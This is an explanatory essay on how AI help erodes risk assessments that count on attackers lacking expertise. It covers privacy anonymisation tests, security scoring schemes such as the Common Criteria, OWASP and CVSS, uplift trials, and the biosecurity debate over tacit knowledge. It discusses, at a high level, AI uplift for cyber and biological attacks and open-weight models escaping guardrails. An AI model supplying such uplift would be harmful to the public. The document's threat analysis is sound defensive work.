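# How AI assistance weakens risk assessments that assume attackers lack expertise

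## What it means to count on attackers lacking skill

A risk assessment is a judgement of how likely a harmful event is and how much harm it would do. Hospitals make such judgements before they share patient records, companies before they put a system online, and governments when they decide which disasters to prepare for. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal agencies, treats risk as typically a function of likelihood and harm.

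The likelihood of a deliberate attack is hard to estimate. For a flood, an assessor can look up how often the river has risen. An attack depends on what somebody decides to do and is able to do, so the past is a poor guide if the people or their tools have changed. NIST has assessors consider an adversary's intent, capability and choice of target. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, British officials score terrorist and cyber attacks in much the same way, balancing the intent of malicious actors against their capability and the vulnerability of their likely targets.

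Being able to carry out an attack takes skill, money, materials and time. Fear of being caught can stop a person who has all four. In 1998 the L0pht, a group of seven hackers from Massachusetts, testified before a US Senate committee, and Senator John Glenn asked whether they could transfer Federal Reserve funds. A member who went by the name Mudge replied that just about everything is possible, depending on the money, time and effort (U.S. Senate, *S. Hrg. 105-609*). By his account, the group had the skill to do it if they really had to, but they would not because they had no money for it and liked not being in jail.

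The skill assumption is the premise, stated or not, that an attack is unlikely because few people have the expertise for it.

Suppose a hospital removes the names from a set of patient records and releases the rest to researchers. It may accept the risk of re-identification (someone linking a record back to the person it describes) because hardly anyone knows how to do the matching. A company makes the same assumption when it leaves a software flaw unrepaired because only an expert could write an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that uses the flaw to do something the owner did not permit. Mudge gave the senators an everyday example. The maker of a good bicycle lock knows that thieves can pick it, but the lock sends novices on to the next bike. Biosecurity has relied even more heavily on attackers lacking skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of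 beginners working on biology problems at a computer, counts specialised expertise and tacit knowledge (know-how acquired by practice) among the most important historical barriers to biological weapons.

It was reasonable to assume that attackers lacked skill, because expertise was scarce and defenders didn't have to spend anything to benefit from that. But nobody maintains this barrier, and an assessor who never wrote the assumption down has no reason to check whether it still holds. If the skill required for an attack falls sharply, the risk estimate may still hold if the attack also needs a material that almost nobody can obtain, but it won't if skill was the only scarce requirement.

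### Skill was losing ground before AI

The L0pht's members told the Senate committee that they could make the internet unusable for the whole country within 30 minutes. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, judged the claim part real and part bravado. The ability they did have came from long study. Mudge testified that the seven had spent well over a decade learning and working in fields such as cryptography, operating systems, network security and telecommunications.

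"Script kiddies" was hackers' slang for people who ran attack programs that others had written, with little idea of how the programs worked. Schneier's *Click Here to Bring Down the Internet* (1998) describes one, Ehud Tenenbaum, an Israeli hacker known as the Analyzer who had become famous for attacks on Pentagon computers. Tenenbaum had downloaded an existing tool that exploited an old flaw. The tool worked because the Pentagon had not installed a free fix that had been available for years.

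The L0pht's own work shows how software can let people without expertise do what experts worked out. Two of its members had written a program to recover passwords from Windows NT, then a common office operating system. One of them testified that, before the program's release, security experts had said this would take thousands of years. The program did it in days, sometimes hours. Military, government and corporate security teams used it to test their own passwords, but anyone with a copy could recover passwords without the group's decade of study.

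Schneier calls this a gap between skill and ability. For most of history the two were nearly the same, since a person who could do something had learned how, but software lets people do things they never learned to do. He adds that the years spent learning a dangerous skill also instil a professional code, a point risk assessments seldom make explicit. Doctors, for example, know how to poison people but very rarely do. A reader of the essay, commenting under the name Winter, suggested that training also screens people, because teachers tend to fail students they consider dangerous and people with poor impulse control seldom finish a long training. Neither offers figures, but if they are right, an assessor who writes "few people could do this" is also counting on those few being mostly decent, and loses both protections when the skill is no longer needed.

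Other readers were unpersuaded. One objected that the real problem is scale, because so many badly protected devices are online, and that anyone who wants to kill can already find a way. The second point implies that motive is scarce and means are not. That may well be true of killing one person, but it is less convincing for causing an epidemic or stealing a national database, where the means have been scarce too. Another reader argued that the number of script kiddies hardly matters, since a defence that stops one of them stops them all. This is a good argument when attackers use copied tools. If a thousand people run the same program, one repair defeats them all, as it would have defeated Tenenbaum. The argument weakens once unskilled attackers can try something different after the first attempt fails.

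### What AI adds

A downloaded tool does only what its writer built it to do, so a user who does not understand it is stuck if the target differs from what the writer expected. An AI model can take a description of the particular case, explain what went wrong and suggest what to try next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how this applies to biological and chemical weapons. Much of the relevant information is already on the internet, but AI systems can reduce the expertise needed to use it by combining it, interpreting it and fitting the advice to a specific activity. Some can help with troubleshooting in real time over video and audio. According to the report, other experts think that equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures still hinder beginners.

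An AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, can also do the attacker's work itself. Schneier writes that current models can break into networks and steal data with little detailed direction, although they do better when skilled people direct them. A person directing such an agent may need to understand even less than a script kiddie, who had to find the right program. However, Ersin Uzun of the Rochester Institute of Technology points out in Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks* that attacks on industrial control systems require deep knowledge of the particular site, which AI tools alone may not have. He still expects more AI-driven attacks on such systems.

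The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in a joint statement on 22 June 2026 that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years".

Developers try to keep their models from helping attackers by using guardrails, measures that make a model or service refuse or block harmful requests. Guardrails work best while the developer runs the model on its own computers and can watch what users ask for. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output, and run the model elsewhere, where its developer can no longer block a request or close an account. Schneier concludes from this that guardrails will fail in the long run, and he considers small open models, especially in groups, already as good as the leading companies' products. That last claim looks too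 strong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published a month after his essay, describes some developers as only "on the cusp" of releasing open-weight models comparable to those whose makers can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. On that account, guardrails can still delay misuse, but probably not for long.

### Three questions that people confuse

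Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise use, usually the internet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses of the word, including OpenAI's occasional use of it to mean the improvement from one version of a model to the next.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to measure uplift as a ratio:

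U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people without AI)

A ratio of 1 means AI added nothing, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it. If people make no progress without AI, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues say this result needs the closest scrutiny, because it means AI has enabled people to do harm they could not have done without it.

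The ratio U is 5 whether the success rate rises from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%, but the two cases imply very different numbers of capable attackers. A comparison group can also have no successes by chance. If one beginner in twenty could manage the task unaided, a group of ten would still have about a 60% chance of producing no successes.

A novice is a person with little or no training in the field tested, but studies and companies define the term differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares how two companies word their capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. Anthropic wrote of people with "basic technical backgrounds", and its later wording mentions undergraduate degrees in science and technology. OpenAI wrote of "novice" actors, and compares them with people who have unlimited access to the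 tools of 2021. A trial on volunteers who had never studied biology would not quite test either threshold. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) therefore recommends that researchers describe the attacker, including motives and resources, before deciding what would count as uplift.

With the terms in place, it is easier to keep apart three questions that public arguments about AI and risk tend to merge.

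Researchers usually measure what a model knows with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which they score and compare models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory troubleshooting, the leading model scored about twice as high as virologists answering within their own specialities, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). That score does not show how much the model would help a beginner, who has to know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, and then do the work. Benchmarks can also understate a model's abilities, because testers sometimes fail to draw out everything it can do. Bengio and colleagues conclude that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk.

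A randomised controlled trial is the best way to measure what a person can achieve with the model. Researchers assign participants at random to work with or without AI, so any difference between the groups beyond chance comes from the AI. However, people in the group without AI may use it secretly, or the developer may update the model halfway through. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that a large trial can take months to plan, run and analyse, by which time attackers may no longer choose the model being tested.

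A trial of people using AI cannot by itself show what an agent could achieve almost alone, which is why Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to add a condition in which the AI does the same task without help. If the AI alone does as well as the person and the AI together, the person was only passing on its output. The AI alone may even do better. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, beginners who deferred more to the model tended to perform better, which suggests that some of the others were holding it back. So a trial in which beginners gain little does not set an upper limit on what an agent could do.

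The skill assumption is a claim about people, so trials with people test it most directly. When an entire attack takes place on computers, results for AI agents may matter more, because the attacker needs little beyond a motive and access to the agent. The beginners in the biology study, however, worked only at a computer, so it would take laboratory trials to show whether gains like theirs carry over to work with living material.

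## How privacy and security assessments score an attacker's skill

Privacy regulators mostly describe the attacker in words and leave the assessor to judge what that attacker could do. Security standards more often score skill in points, which the assessor combines with points for other factors. Both methods can go wrong when AI help lowers the skill an attack needs. A verbal test reflects the change the next time someone applies it, but a recorded score stays the same until someone reassesses it.

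### Privacy: who might identify a person

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, covers personal data but not anonymous data. An organisation that wants to release records as anonymous must therefore decide whether anyone could still identify the people they describe. The test is in Recital 26, an explanatory passage that Britain kept in its own version of the law. The assessor must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify a person, whether by the organisation or by somebody else. Relevant factors include cost and time, given the available technology and "technological developments".

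Recital 26 accounts for expertise only indirectly, through the cost and time of identifying people. Identifying thousands of strangers is expensive if only a trained analyst can match the records and each person takes a day, so an assessor can reasonably call it unlikely. If a beginner can use software to do the matching, identification becomes cheap, and an assessor applying the same wording would reach the opposite conclusion.

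Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, argue that AI is weakening the anonymity of location data. Researchers had long known that a handful of places and times can single out most phone users. But only skilled analysts could connect the coordinates to a name, and the labour this took protected those users. Statisticians call this de facto anonymity: identification is possible in principle but takes too much effort to be likely. The AI agents that Thees and colleagues tested did the work in minutes, at a cost of dollars per person, so they think AI "strengthens the case" that identification is reasonably likely under Recital 26. They tested a high-risk case, with data clustered around people's real home and work addresses, so an assessor should not assume the conclusion applies to every dataset.

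Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), turns the recital into a procedure called the motivated intruder test. Under the ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, an organisation imagines someone who wants to identify a person in the data and judges whether that intruder would be likely to succeed. The intruder is "reasonably competent", can use the internet, libraries and public documents, and makes enquiries, for instance by advertising for people with information. The ICO's examples include journalists, stalkers, estranged partners and industrial spies.

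In its 2012 code of practice, the ICO told organisations not to assume that an intruder had specialist knowledge such as hacking skills. Its current guidance says that, depending on what the data is worth to them, an intruder "may well use specialist knowledge or equipment", or even commit crimes, and that organisations should consider stronger intruders for financial data and confidential files. The assumed skill now depends on how valuable the data looks, so an organisation releasing dull-looking data can still assume an intruder without special training. The ICO warns, however, that such data can also do harm, for example when a supermarket record reveals a customer's health condition.

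The ICO also lists AI chatbots among the obvious sources an intruder might use, along with press archives, genealogy websites and the electoral roll. This is sensible, but it counts a chatbot only as another place to look things up. A model can also do part of the investigating, in which case the person using it need not be competent. An organisation that reads the list narrowly will try a few chatbot queries without changing its estimate of the intruder's ability. The ICO acknowledges that organisations themselves may need specialist knowledge to judge whether someone could match a complex dataset with public records. An organisation that has to hire a specialist for this may assume that an intruder would need one too, even though a model could do some of the intruder's work.

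In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) allows hospitals to de-identify health records in two ways. They can remove 18 listed kinds of identifier, or they can use expert determination. In expert determination, a person with suitable statistical training must conclude that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the methods and results.

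The rule gives no number for "very small", and guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services leaves experts to define it based on the anticipated recipient's ability to identify someone. An expert could therefore judge the same file differently depending on whether it is going to data scientists or to administrators with no statistical training. That distinction is weaker if the administrators have a capable AI model on their laptops. The ICO's test is less exposed to this mistake because British organisations must also consider hackers and rogue employees who were never meant to have the data.

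### Security: points for expertise

Laboratories use the Common Criteria, an international set of standards, to evaluate the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems. Under Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), an evaluator who finds a possible weakness scores how hard it would be to exploit by adding up points for five factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity (how much access the attacker needs) and equipment. Harder attacks get more points, so manufacturers want a high total.

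Expertise has four levels. A layman, with no particular expertise, adds nothing to the total. A proficient person, who is familiar with how that type of product behaves, adds 3 points, and so does a group of proficient people. An expert, who knows the underlying algorithms, protocols and hardware and the techniques for devising new attacks, adds 6. "Multiple experts" adds 8, but only if separate steps of the attack need expert knowledge of quite different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography.

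Expertise adds at most eight points, compared with 19 for time and 11 for knowledge of the product. But the assumption about skill affects several rows of the table, because how long an attack takes depends on who attempts it, and the Common Criteria methodology acknowledges that attackers can often substitute one factor for another, such as expertise for time. An assessor who revises only the expertise row may therefore miss most of the change.

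The total gives a rating of the ability an attacker would need, which the standard calls attack potential:

| Total points | Attack potential needed |
|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate |
| 20–24 | High |
| 25 or more | Beyond High |

A product can pass despite a weakness if exploiting it would be beyond the attacker the product is supposed to resist. The evaluator records such a weakness as a "residual vulnerability". The evaluator must also report the value chosen for each of the five factors, so anyone with access to the report can see how much of the total came from the attacker's presumed lack of skill and recalculate the total.

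The methodology normally links expertise to equipment, since unskilled attackers can't do much with sophisticated tools. But it notes that this link doesn't hold when other people create tools that need little expertise and distribute them freely. It also says that the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology.

Specialists have already adapted the table for some products. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, compares the general table with the one for smart cards, which scores finding an attack separately from using it. This separation is useful for thinking about AI because a copied tool spares later attackers the work of finding the attack, while an AI model may also help the first attacker find it.

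Carmakers use a closely related method. ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for cyber security in road vehicles, requires them to rate the feasibility of each attack as high, medium, low or very low. One of its approaches uses the same five factors as the Common Criteria, and an annex suggests the same 0, 3, 6 and 8 points for expertise. The standard also allows two approaches that don't count skill. One depends only on how remotely the attacker can operate, and the other borrows from CVSS, a scoring system for software flaws. Two carmakers could therefore follow the standard correctly and rate the same weakness differently, and AI help would undermine only the rating that counts skill.

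### Re-scoring an invented attack

The estimates below are illustrative and describe an unspecified attack on an unspecified product. Only the point values and the ratings come from the Common Criteria.

| Factor | Original estimate | Points | Estimate with AI help | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to two months | 7 | Up to two weeks | 2 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | Proficient | 3 |
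| Knowledge of the product | Restricted | 3 | Public | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy | 1 | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 | Specialised | 4 |
| **Total** | | **21** | | **10** |
| **Rating** | | **High** | | **Enhanced-Basic** |

No single row changes very much, and the attacker still needs some familiarity with the product type and still has to obtain the same equipment. Yet the total falls by more than half, from 21 points to 10, and the rating drops by two levels. A product that has to resist attackers of Moderate potential would pass with this weakness at 21 points. At 10 points, the same product would fail both that level and the next less demanding one.

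Lowering only the expertise score gives a total of 18 points, or Moderate, which is enough to fail the product at the level it had passed. But this total understates how much easier the attack has become.

The knowledge row is the most doubtful of the three. "Restricted" means information that the developer shares only under a non-disclosure agreement, and an AI model cannot supply documents it has had no access to. It might help an attacker get more out of public material and so need those documents less. If it doesn't, the row stays at 3 and the total is 13, which is still Enhanced-Basic, so the conclusion does not depend on this row.

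Suppose the attack had depended more on access and equipment, requiring custom-built equipment (7 points) and at least a month of access to the product (10 points). Without AI help, the total would have been 33, or Beyond High. The same reductions in time, expertise and knowledge would lower it to 22, which is High, and the product would fail only at the most demanding level. AI help removes 11 points in both versions, but in this one the attacker still needs the equipment and access, which have little to do with skill.

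Real assessors would have to justify each reduction. They cannot determine its size from the table, so they need evidence from trials and incidents.

### Skill as a reason to expect an attack

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, or OWASP, publishes a method for rating risks in software applications. The tester scores eight factors from 0 to 9 and averages them to get a likelihood. One factor is the technical skill of the likely attackers. Attackers with no technical skills score 1, advanced computer users score 5, and people with "security penetration skills" score 9.

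OWASP's score rises with the skill that attackers have, and a higher score means more danger, whereas Common Criteria points rise with the skill that an attack needs, and a higher total means less danger. The two are easy to confuse, and people have confused them. On an archived OWASP (2018) discussion page, an editor with the username Jameswartell complained that the last five edits had been people reversing one another.

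Another user, kxp43, thought the scale was backwards. Kxp43 argued that a flaw that let someone with no skill get every credit card number with one click should receive the highest likelihood, yet a skill level of 1 would pull the score down. Jameswartell replied that the skill factor describes who is expected to attack, and that a separate factor, ease of exploit, covers how hard the attack is. His company had some systems that he expected foreign governments to target and some entertainment software that they would probably ignore, so the same bug was a greater risk in the targeted systems.

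Jameswartell's reading fits the instructions better, since OWASP tells testers to use the worst-case attacker. But AI help makes his distinction harder to apply, because OWASP does not specify whether an attacker's skill includes what their tools can do. If an amateur has an AI agent that can find and exploit flaws, a tester could leave the amateur's skill at 1 and raise ease of exploit to 9, the score for "automated tools available", or treat the amateur and the agent together as a skilled attacker.

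Averaging also reduces the effect of the change. Moving one of eight factors from 1 to 9 raises the likelihood by exactly one point, and the bands for low, medium and high are each three points wide. In OWASP's sample calculation, the factors average 4.375, which is medium. If ease of discovery rose from 3 to 9 and ease of exploit from 6 to 9, because tools had automated both, the average would be 5.5, which is still medium. OWASP lets organisations give some factors more weight, and those worried about AI help probably should. Its page now opens with a disclaimer about the debate over the skill factor and refers readers to alternatives, including the NIST guide. OWASP no longer accepts edits on that point.

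In that guide, NIST nearly states the skill assumption as a rule. If adversaries know that an attack requires more capability than they have, the assessor does not expect them to attempt it. But a beginner whom a chatbot has made overconfident may not realize that an attack is still beyond them and may try it anyway, and a failed attempt can also do damage.

How much the rule matters depends on how the assessor combines two estimates, the likelihood of an attempt and the likelihood that an attempt would cause harm. NIST lets the organisation choose the method. If it takes the lower of the two values, a judgement that adversaries lack the skill to try keeps the overall likelihood low, even if an attempt would probably cause harm. Or it may assume that adversaries will attempt whatever could cause harm, and use only the second estimate. This option would be safer for an organisation that doubts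 its judgement of attackers' skill, although capability still affects whether an attempt succeeds. NIST also tells organisations to make their assumptions about attackers explicit, so an assessor who follows the guide should at least have a written record of the skill assumption.

### Attack complexity in CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives software flaws a severity score from 0 to 10, based partly on attack complexity, which is rated low or high. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification of the current version 4.0, defines attack complexity by whether an attacker must get past security measures built into the vulnerable system. A high rating therefore doesn't mean that only an expert could carry out the attack. If an attacker can exploit a flaw reliably without getting past such measures, its complexity is low, "independent of the attacker's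 knowledge or capabilities". The metric also leaves out how much time or how many attempts an attack would take.

Getting past such measures usually takes skill, so attacks with a high complexity value often require expertise. But AI help is no reason to change the value. If a model helps a beginner defeat a protection, the protection is still there and the complexity is still high. It is a mistake to treat a high value as evidence that few people could carry out the attack.

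The base score, the part of CVSS that describes the flaw itself, assumes throughout that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the flaw and advanced knowledge of the target. Analysts consider the number of possible attackers only when they score access, where a flaw that people can reach over the internet scores higher than one that requires touching the device.

Unskilled attackers appear only in a separate metric, exploit maturity. FIRST explains that publishing easy-to-use exploit code or instructions adds unskilled people to the pool of potential attackers. If an organisation leaves the metric blank, CVSS uses the worst case, in which attacks have occurred or tools to simplify them exist. An organisation that knows of no attacks, no such tools and no public exploit code can choose "unreported" and get a lower score.

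The lower score can reintroduce the assumption that attackers lack skill. It is harder to justify if most attackers can ask an AI model to write an exploit instead of waiting for an expert to publish one. FIRST gives exploit toolkits as its example of a tool that simplifies attacks and does not mention general-purpose models, so analysts could reasonably disagree about whether a model that writes working exploits counts. Until FIRST settles the question, leaving the metric blank is the cautious choice.

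### Which schemes require a second look

The ICO says an organisation that decides its data is anonymous must document the decision and keep it under review as technologies change, and should reassess if a new attack affects its protections. In one of the ICO's examples, a public authority releases yearly statistics about a programme for three years but refuses in the fourth because the programme has shrunk, a well-publicised event has given people a motive to try to identify individuals, and more information has become public. Better AI tools could also justify a refusal. However, review does little to protect data that is already public, which the ICO says is almost impossible to retract. The ICO is reviewing its guidance following the Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025, so the guidance may change.

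NIST (2012) tells organisations to monitor adversaries' capabilities and update their assessments at intervals they choose. The current revision dates from September 2012, so the duty to watch for more capable attackers is much older than today's AI models. ISO/SAE 21434 likewise requires carmakers to keep monitoring for new cyber security information after a vehicle goes on sale.

HIPAA's rule is looser. It puts no expiry date on an expert's determination, although some experts choose to limit theirs to a fixed period.

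Evaluators search for publicly known attacks during a Common Criteria evaluation, and later advances do not change the points in the finished report. The supporting documents do get new editions. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, came out only 18 months after the previous edition. But new scoring guidance helps an existing product only if someone evaluates that product again.

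CVSS treats the base score as constant over time, which is reasonable because the score does not include attacker skill. Organisations are supposed to update exploit maturity as often as possible. FIRST requires a string of values alongside a published score, but the string has no date, so a reader cannot tell from it when somebody last checked for exploit code.

OWASP's method includes the attacker's skill in its score, but none of its six steps is to review the rating. It produces a severity label without a date. A team can later check which attackers it had in mind, and what tools it assumed they had, only if it kept its notes from the assessment.

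## The argument that biological weapons need hands-on know-how

In biosecurity, people who assume that attackers lack expertise usually argue that scientists have published instructions for most of the relevant laboratory techniques, but that following them takes tacit knowledge. Someone who lacks it, they argue, will probably fail without understanding why. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, made the best-known case for this view in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She interviewed veterans of the American and Soviet weapons programmes and compared those programmes with the smaller ones of Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult.

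Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the main obstacle to a biological weapon comes after obtaining the organism. With nuclear weapons it comes early, because producing enriched uranium or plutonium takes large facilities. She thinks analysts who applied the nuclear model to biology wrongly concluded that biological weapons must be easy to make because germs are much easier to obtain. Living organisms change and react to how people handle them, so obtaining one is only the start of a long period of trial and error. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, an article that preceded the book, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) wrote that even gathering the relevant information and expertise does not guarantee success, because intangible factors also matter. In the book, she traces many of these factors to how people organise and manage a programme.

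### Five disappointing programmes

According to the book, the Soviet Union spent an estimated $35 billion on biological weapons over about sixty years. It produced germs by the ton, but its work on engineered germs, the main aim of the program's last two decades, never got past the exploratory stage.

The clearest example of missing know-how comes from that programme. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent samples and extensive written procedures to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The staff could not make it. They took five years to achieve production, and they filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Even then, adapting the process to the factory's equipment, people and surroundings took three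 more years of testing, and the result differed from the original.

The United States had skilled scientists and good facilities, yet in 27 years its programme was largely unable to produce a weapon that met military requirements. In a collection of scholars' reviews of the book (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), Lynn Eden attributes this to poor coordination, repeated reorganisation and generally low priority. Iraq began with a reasonable scientific base, then replaced professional scientists with party loyalists. South Africa's programme made only poisons for assassinations.

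Aum Shinrikyo is the most cited case because it was a terrorist group with almost everything except experience. CTC Sentinel (2026) describes tens of thousands of followers, deliberately recruited scientists, and hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. In 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. The cult also had a biological programme, but when members sprayed what they believed was anthrax from a rooftop, they harmed nobody. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames management as well as inexperience. The leaders punished failure, so staff reported fake results, and the group lost know-how when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for fear of discovery.

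This kind of secrecy recurs in her cases. People pick up tacit knowledge by working side by side and talking freely about mistakes, and a covert programme has to prevent much of that. She therefore wants international inspections even if they never catch anyone, because the prospect of one can make a group stop work, move its equipment and destroy its notes.

### Weak, somatic and communal knowledge

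The term "tacit knowledge" covers several things, and AI help affects each differently. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), a critique from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, distinguishes three kinds.

Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that experts could put into words but usually haven't, or that is hard to find in writing. A baker who can tell that dough is too wet could explain the signs if asked. Somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other bodily experience, such as the sense of balance needed to ride a bicycle, which nobody learns by reading. Communal tacit knowledge is the coordinated expertise of a group. A surgical team may work well partly because its members have learned to anticipate one another, and none of them could write down everything the team knows.

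A chatbot can most easily supply weak tacit knowledge, if somebody has recorded it or the model can infer it. It can describe a movement, but the user still has to practise it. Communal knowledge is even harder to get from a chatbot, because it comes from people working together. Revill and Jefferson argued in 2014 that information technology had already helped to erode some aspects of tacit knowledge.

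Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI changes much. She argues that new tools, including AI, require new expertise to solve the problems they create (as summarised by George Mason University, 2024). In a later article, she adds that a beginner cannot tell whether a model's advice is correct, and that even perfect instructions would not give the beginner laboratory skills or the ability to adjust for local conditions. She accuses other analysts of defining tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips that someone could write down. She also thinks no single person can hold all the knowledge a weapon requires, because each stage, from choosing a germ to releasing it, needs different expertise.

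She also points out that people have predicted this kind of "de-skilling" with each new biotechnology since the 1980s. That history is a fair reason not to take such predictions on trust, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because earlier laboratory tools could not discuss with their users why an experiment had failed.

Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI argues on similar grounds that the barrier holds for now. In *Tacit Knowledge*, she writes that biology works by apprenticeship, and that someone in an improvised laboratory without a mentor might fail for weeks and never learn why. She expects automation to absorb more of this know-how in time, although Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that human experts still had to build and support one recent automated laboratory.

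### SecureBio's reply

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier. Their complaint is that people put it in the same category as skills that students learn in a few weeks, which makes the whole barrier look higher than it is. They arrange the skills by how long each takes to learn:

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
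| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common problems | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to different conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing problems that the instructions don't cover | Years |

As evidence that basic skills are common, they cite the about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, a biological engineering competition, each year. Amateurs have learned such skills in community laboratories, and some teenagers have learned them at home. Training material is easy to find, they write, and many procedures work despite a fair number of mistakes.

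This would matter little if a biological attack required the skills at the bottom of the table. Jia and colleagues say that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills, so relying on attackers' inexperience is a weak security strategy. Their conclusion depends on the claim about skills, which is hard for outsiders to judge because a detailed public defence of it would help attackers. An assessor without access to confidential advice should probably treat the claim as a serious possibility, but one that expert readers dispute.

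In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they count on attackers lacking tacit knowledge. They define tacit knowledge as knowledge that people cannot easily articulate, then break it down into separate capabilities. If each of these can be described in words, an AI model might be able to teach it. They also held conversations with three 2024 models and judged the technical guidance to be accurate. Stephen Turner, a University of Virginia researcher, explains their reasoning in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026).

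Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no real scientific training and no teacher. He learned from the internet, made choices that his sources did not settle, and solved problems as they came up. They consider his work more complex than the laboratory work that animal viruses require.

Breivik shows that a determined person can acquire considerable practical skill alone, which is evidence against the view that an apprenticeship is always necessary. But he worked with chemicals, and Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a study of Aum Shinrikyo, distinguished chemical from biological weapons when he presented the study. He said that a properly trained person making a chemical weapon can follow the recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates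 Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Breivik is also only one success, and nobody knows how many people with similar plans gave up.

Brent and McKelvey have good reason to say that models can explain more than critics assume. But their conversations with models do not show that a beginner could do the work after reading an explanation, just as someone who reads a description of every movement in riding a bicycle will still fall off.

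### What was missing in each case

The historical programmes are the best evidence for the barrier, so it matters which kind of know-how they lacked.

Stepnogorsk comes closest to a clean test. The staff had the documents and the samples but succeeded only after the designers arrived, so the documents must have left out something essential. The case does not show what kind of knowledge the designers supplied. If they mainly answered questions, the missing knowledge was weak, meaning somebody could have written it down. If they had to demonstrate, some of it was somatic, and if it took several of them together, some was communal. The case does show that people who were not beginners could fail with good instructions, which is evidence against the view that access to information is enough.

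An assessor can learn much less about beginners from the American programme, because its scientists had the skills and its troubles came from poor management and changing priorities. A lone attacker has no rival departments, but he also has no colleagues, so if the task needs several kinds of expertise he must learn them all himself. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and SecureBio would draw opposite conclusions from this, because they disagree about how much expertise the easiest attack requires.

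Iraq lost capable people by choosing loyalty over competence, so its failure is weak evidence of how hard those people's skills are to learn. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist and one of the book's reviewers, questions whether South Africa's program failed. Its main task was to develop weapons for assassination, and it did so.

More broadly, Hymans objects that the book never defines success. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk, and he writes that it might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the city. Yet the book dates large-scale testing of the Soviet anthrax weapon to the late 1980s. A programme that falls well short of what an army wants can still cause a catastrophe, so the record of military disappointments may make civilians seem safer than they are. This is a serious weakness in the historical argument, though Hymans still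 calls the idea of a lone terrorist making such weapons in a basement "a complete Hollywood fantasy".

Aum Shinrikyo produced a working chemical weapon but no working biological one, under the same leaders and with the same habit of punishing failure. Bad management alone therefore does not explain the difference, which suggests that the biological work required something the cult's scientists lacked. Olvera thinks they lacked experience with the particular steps. But the cult's members went ahead with an attack without recognising that it would not work, which looks more like poor judgement than poor manual skill. If so, Aum's failure supports the part of the barrier that SecureBio accepts, but is weak evidence about the basic skills that SecureBio considers easy.

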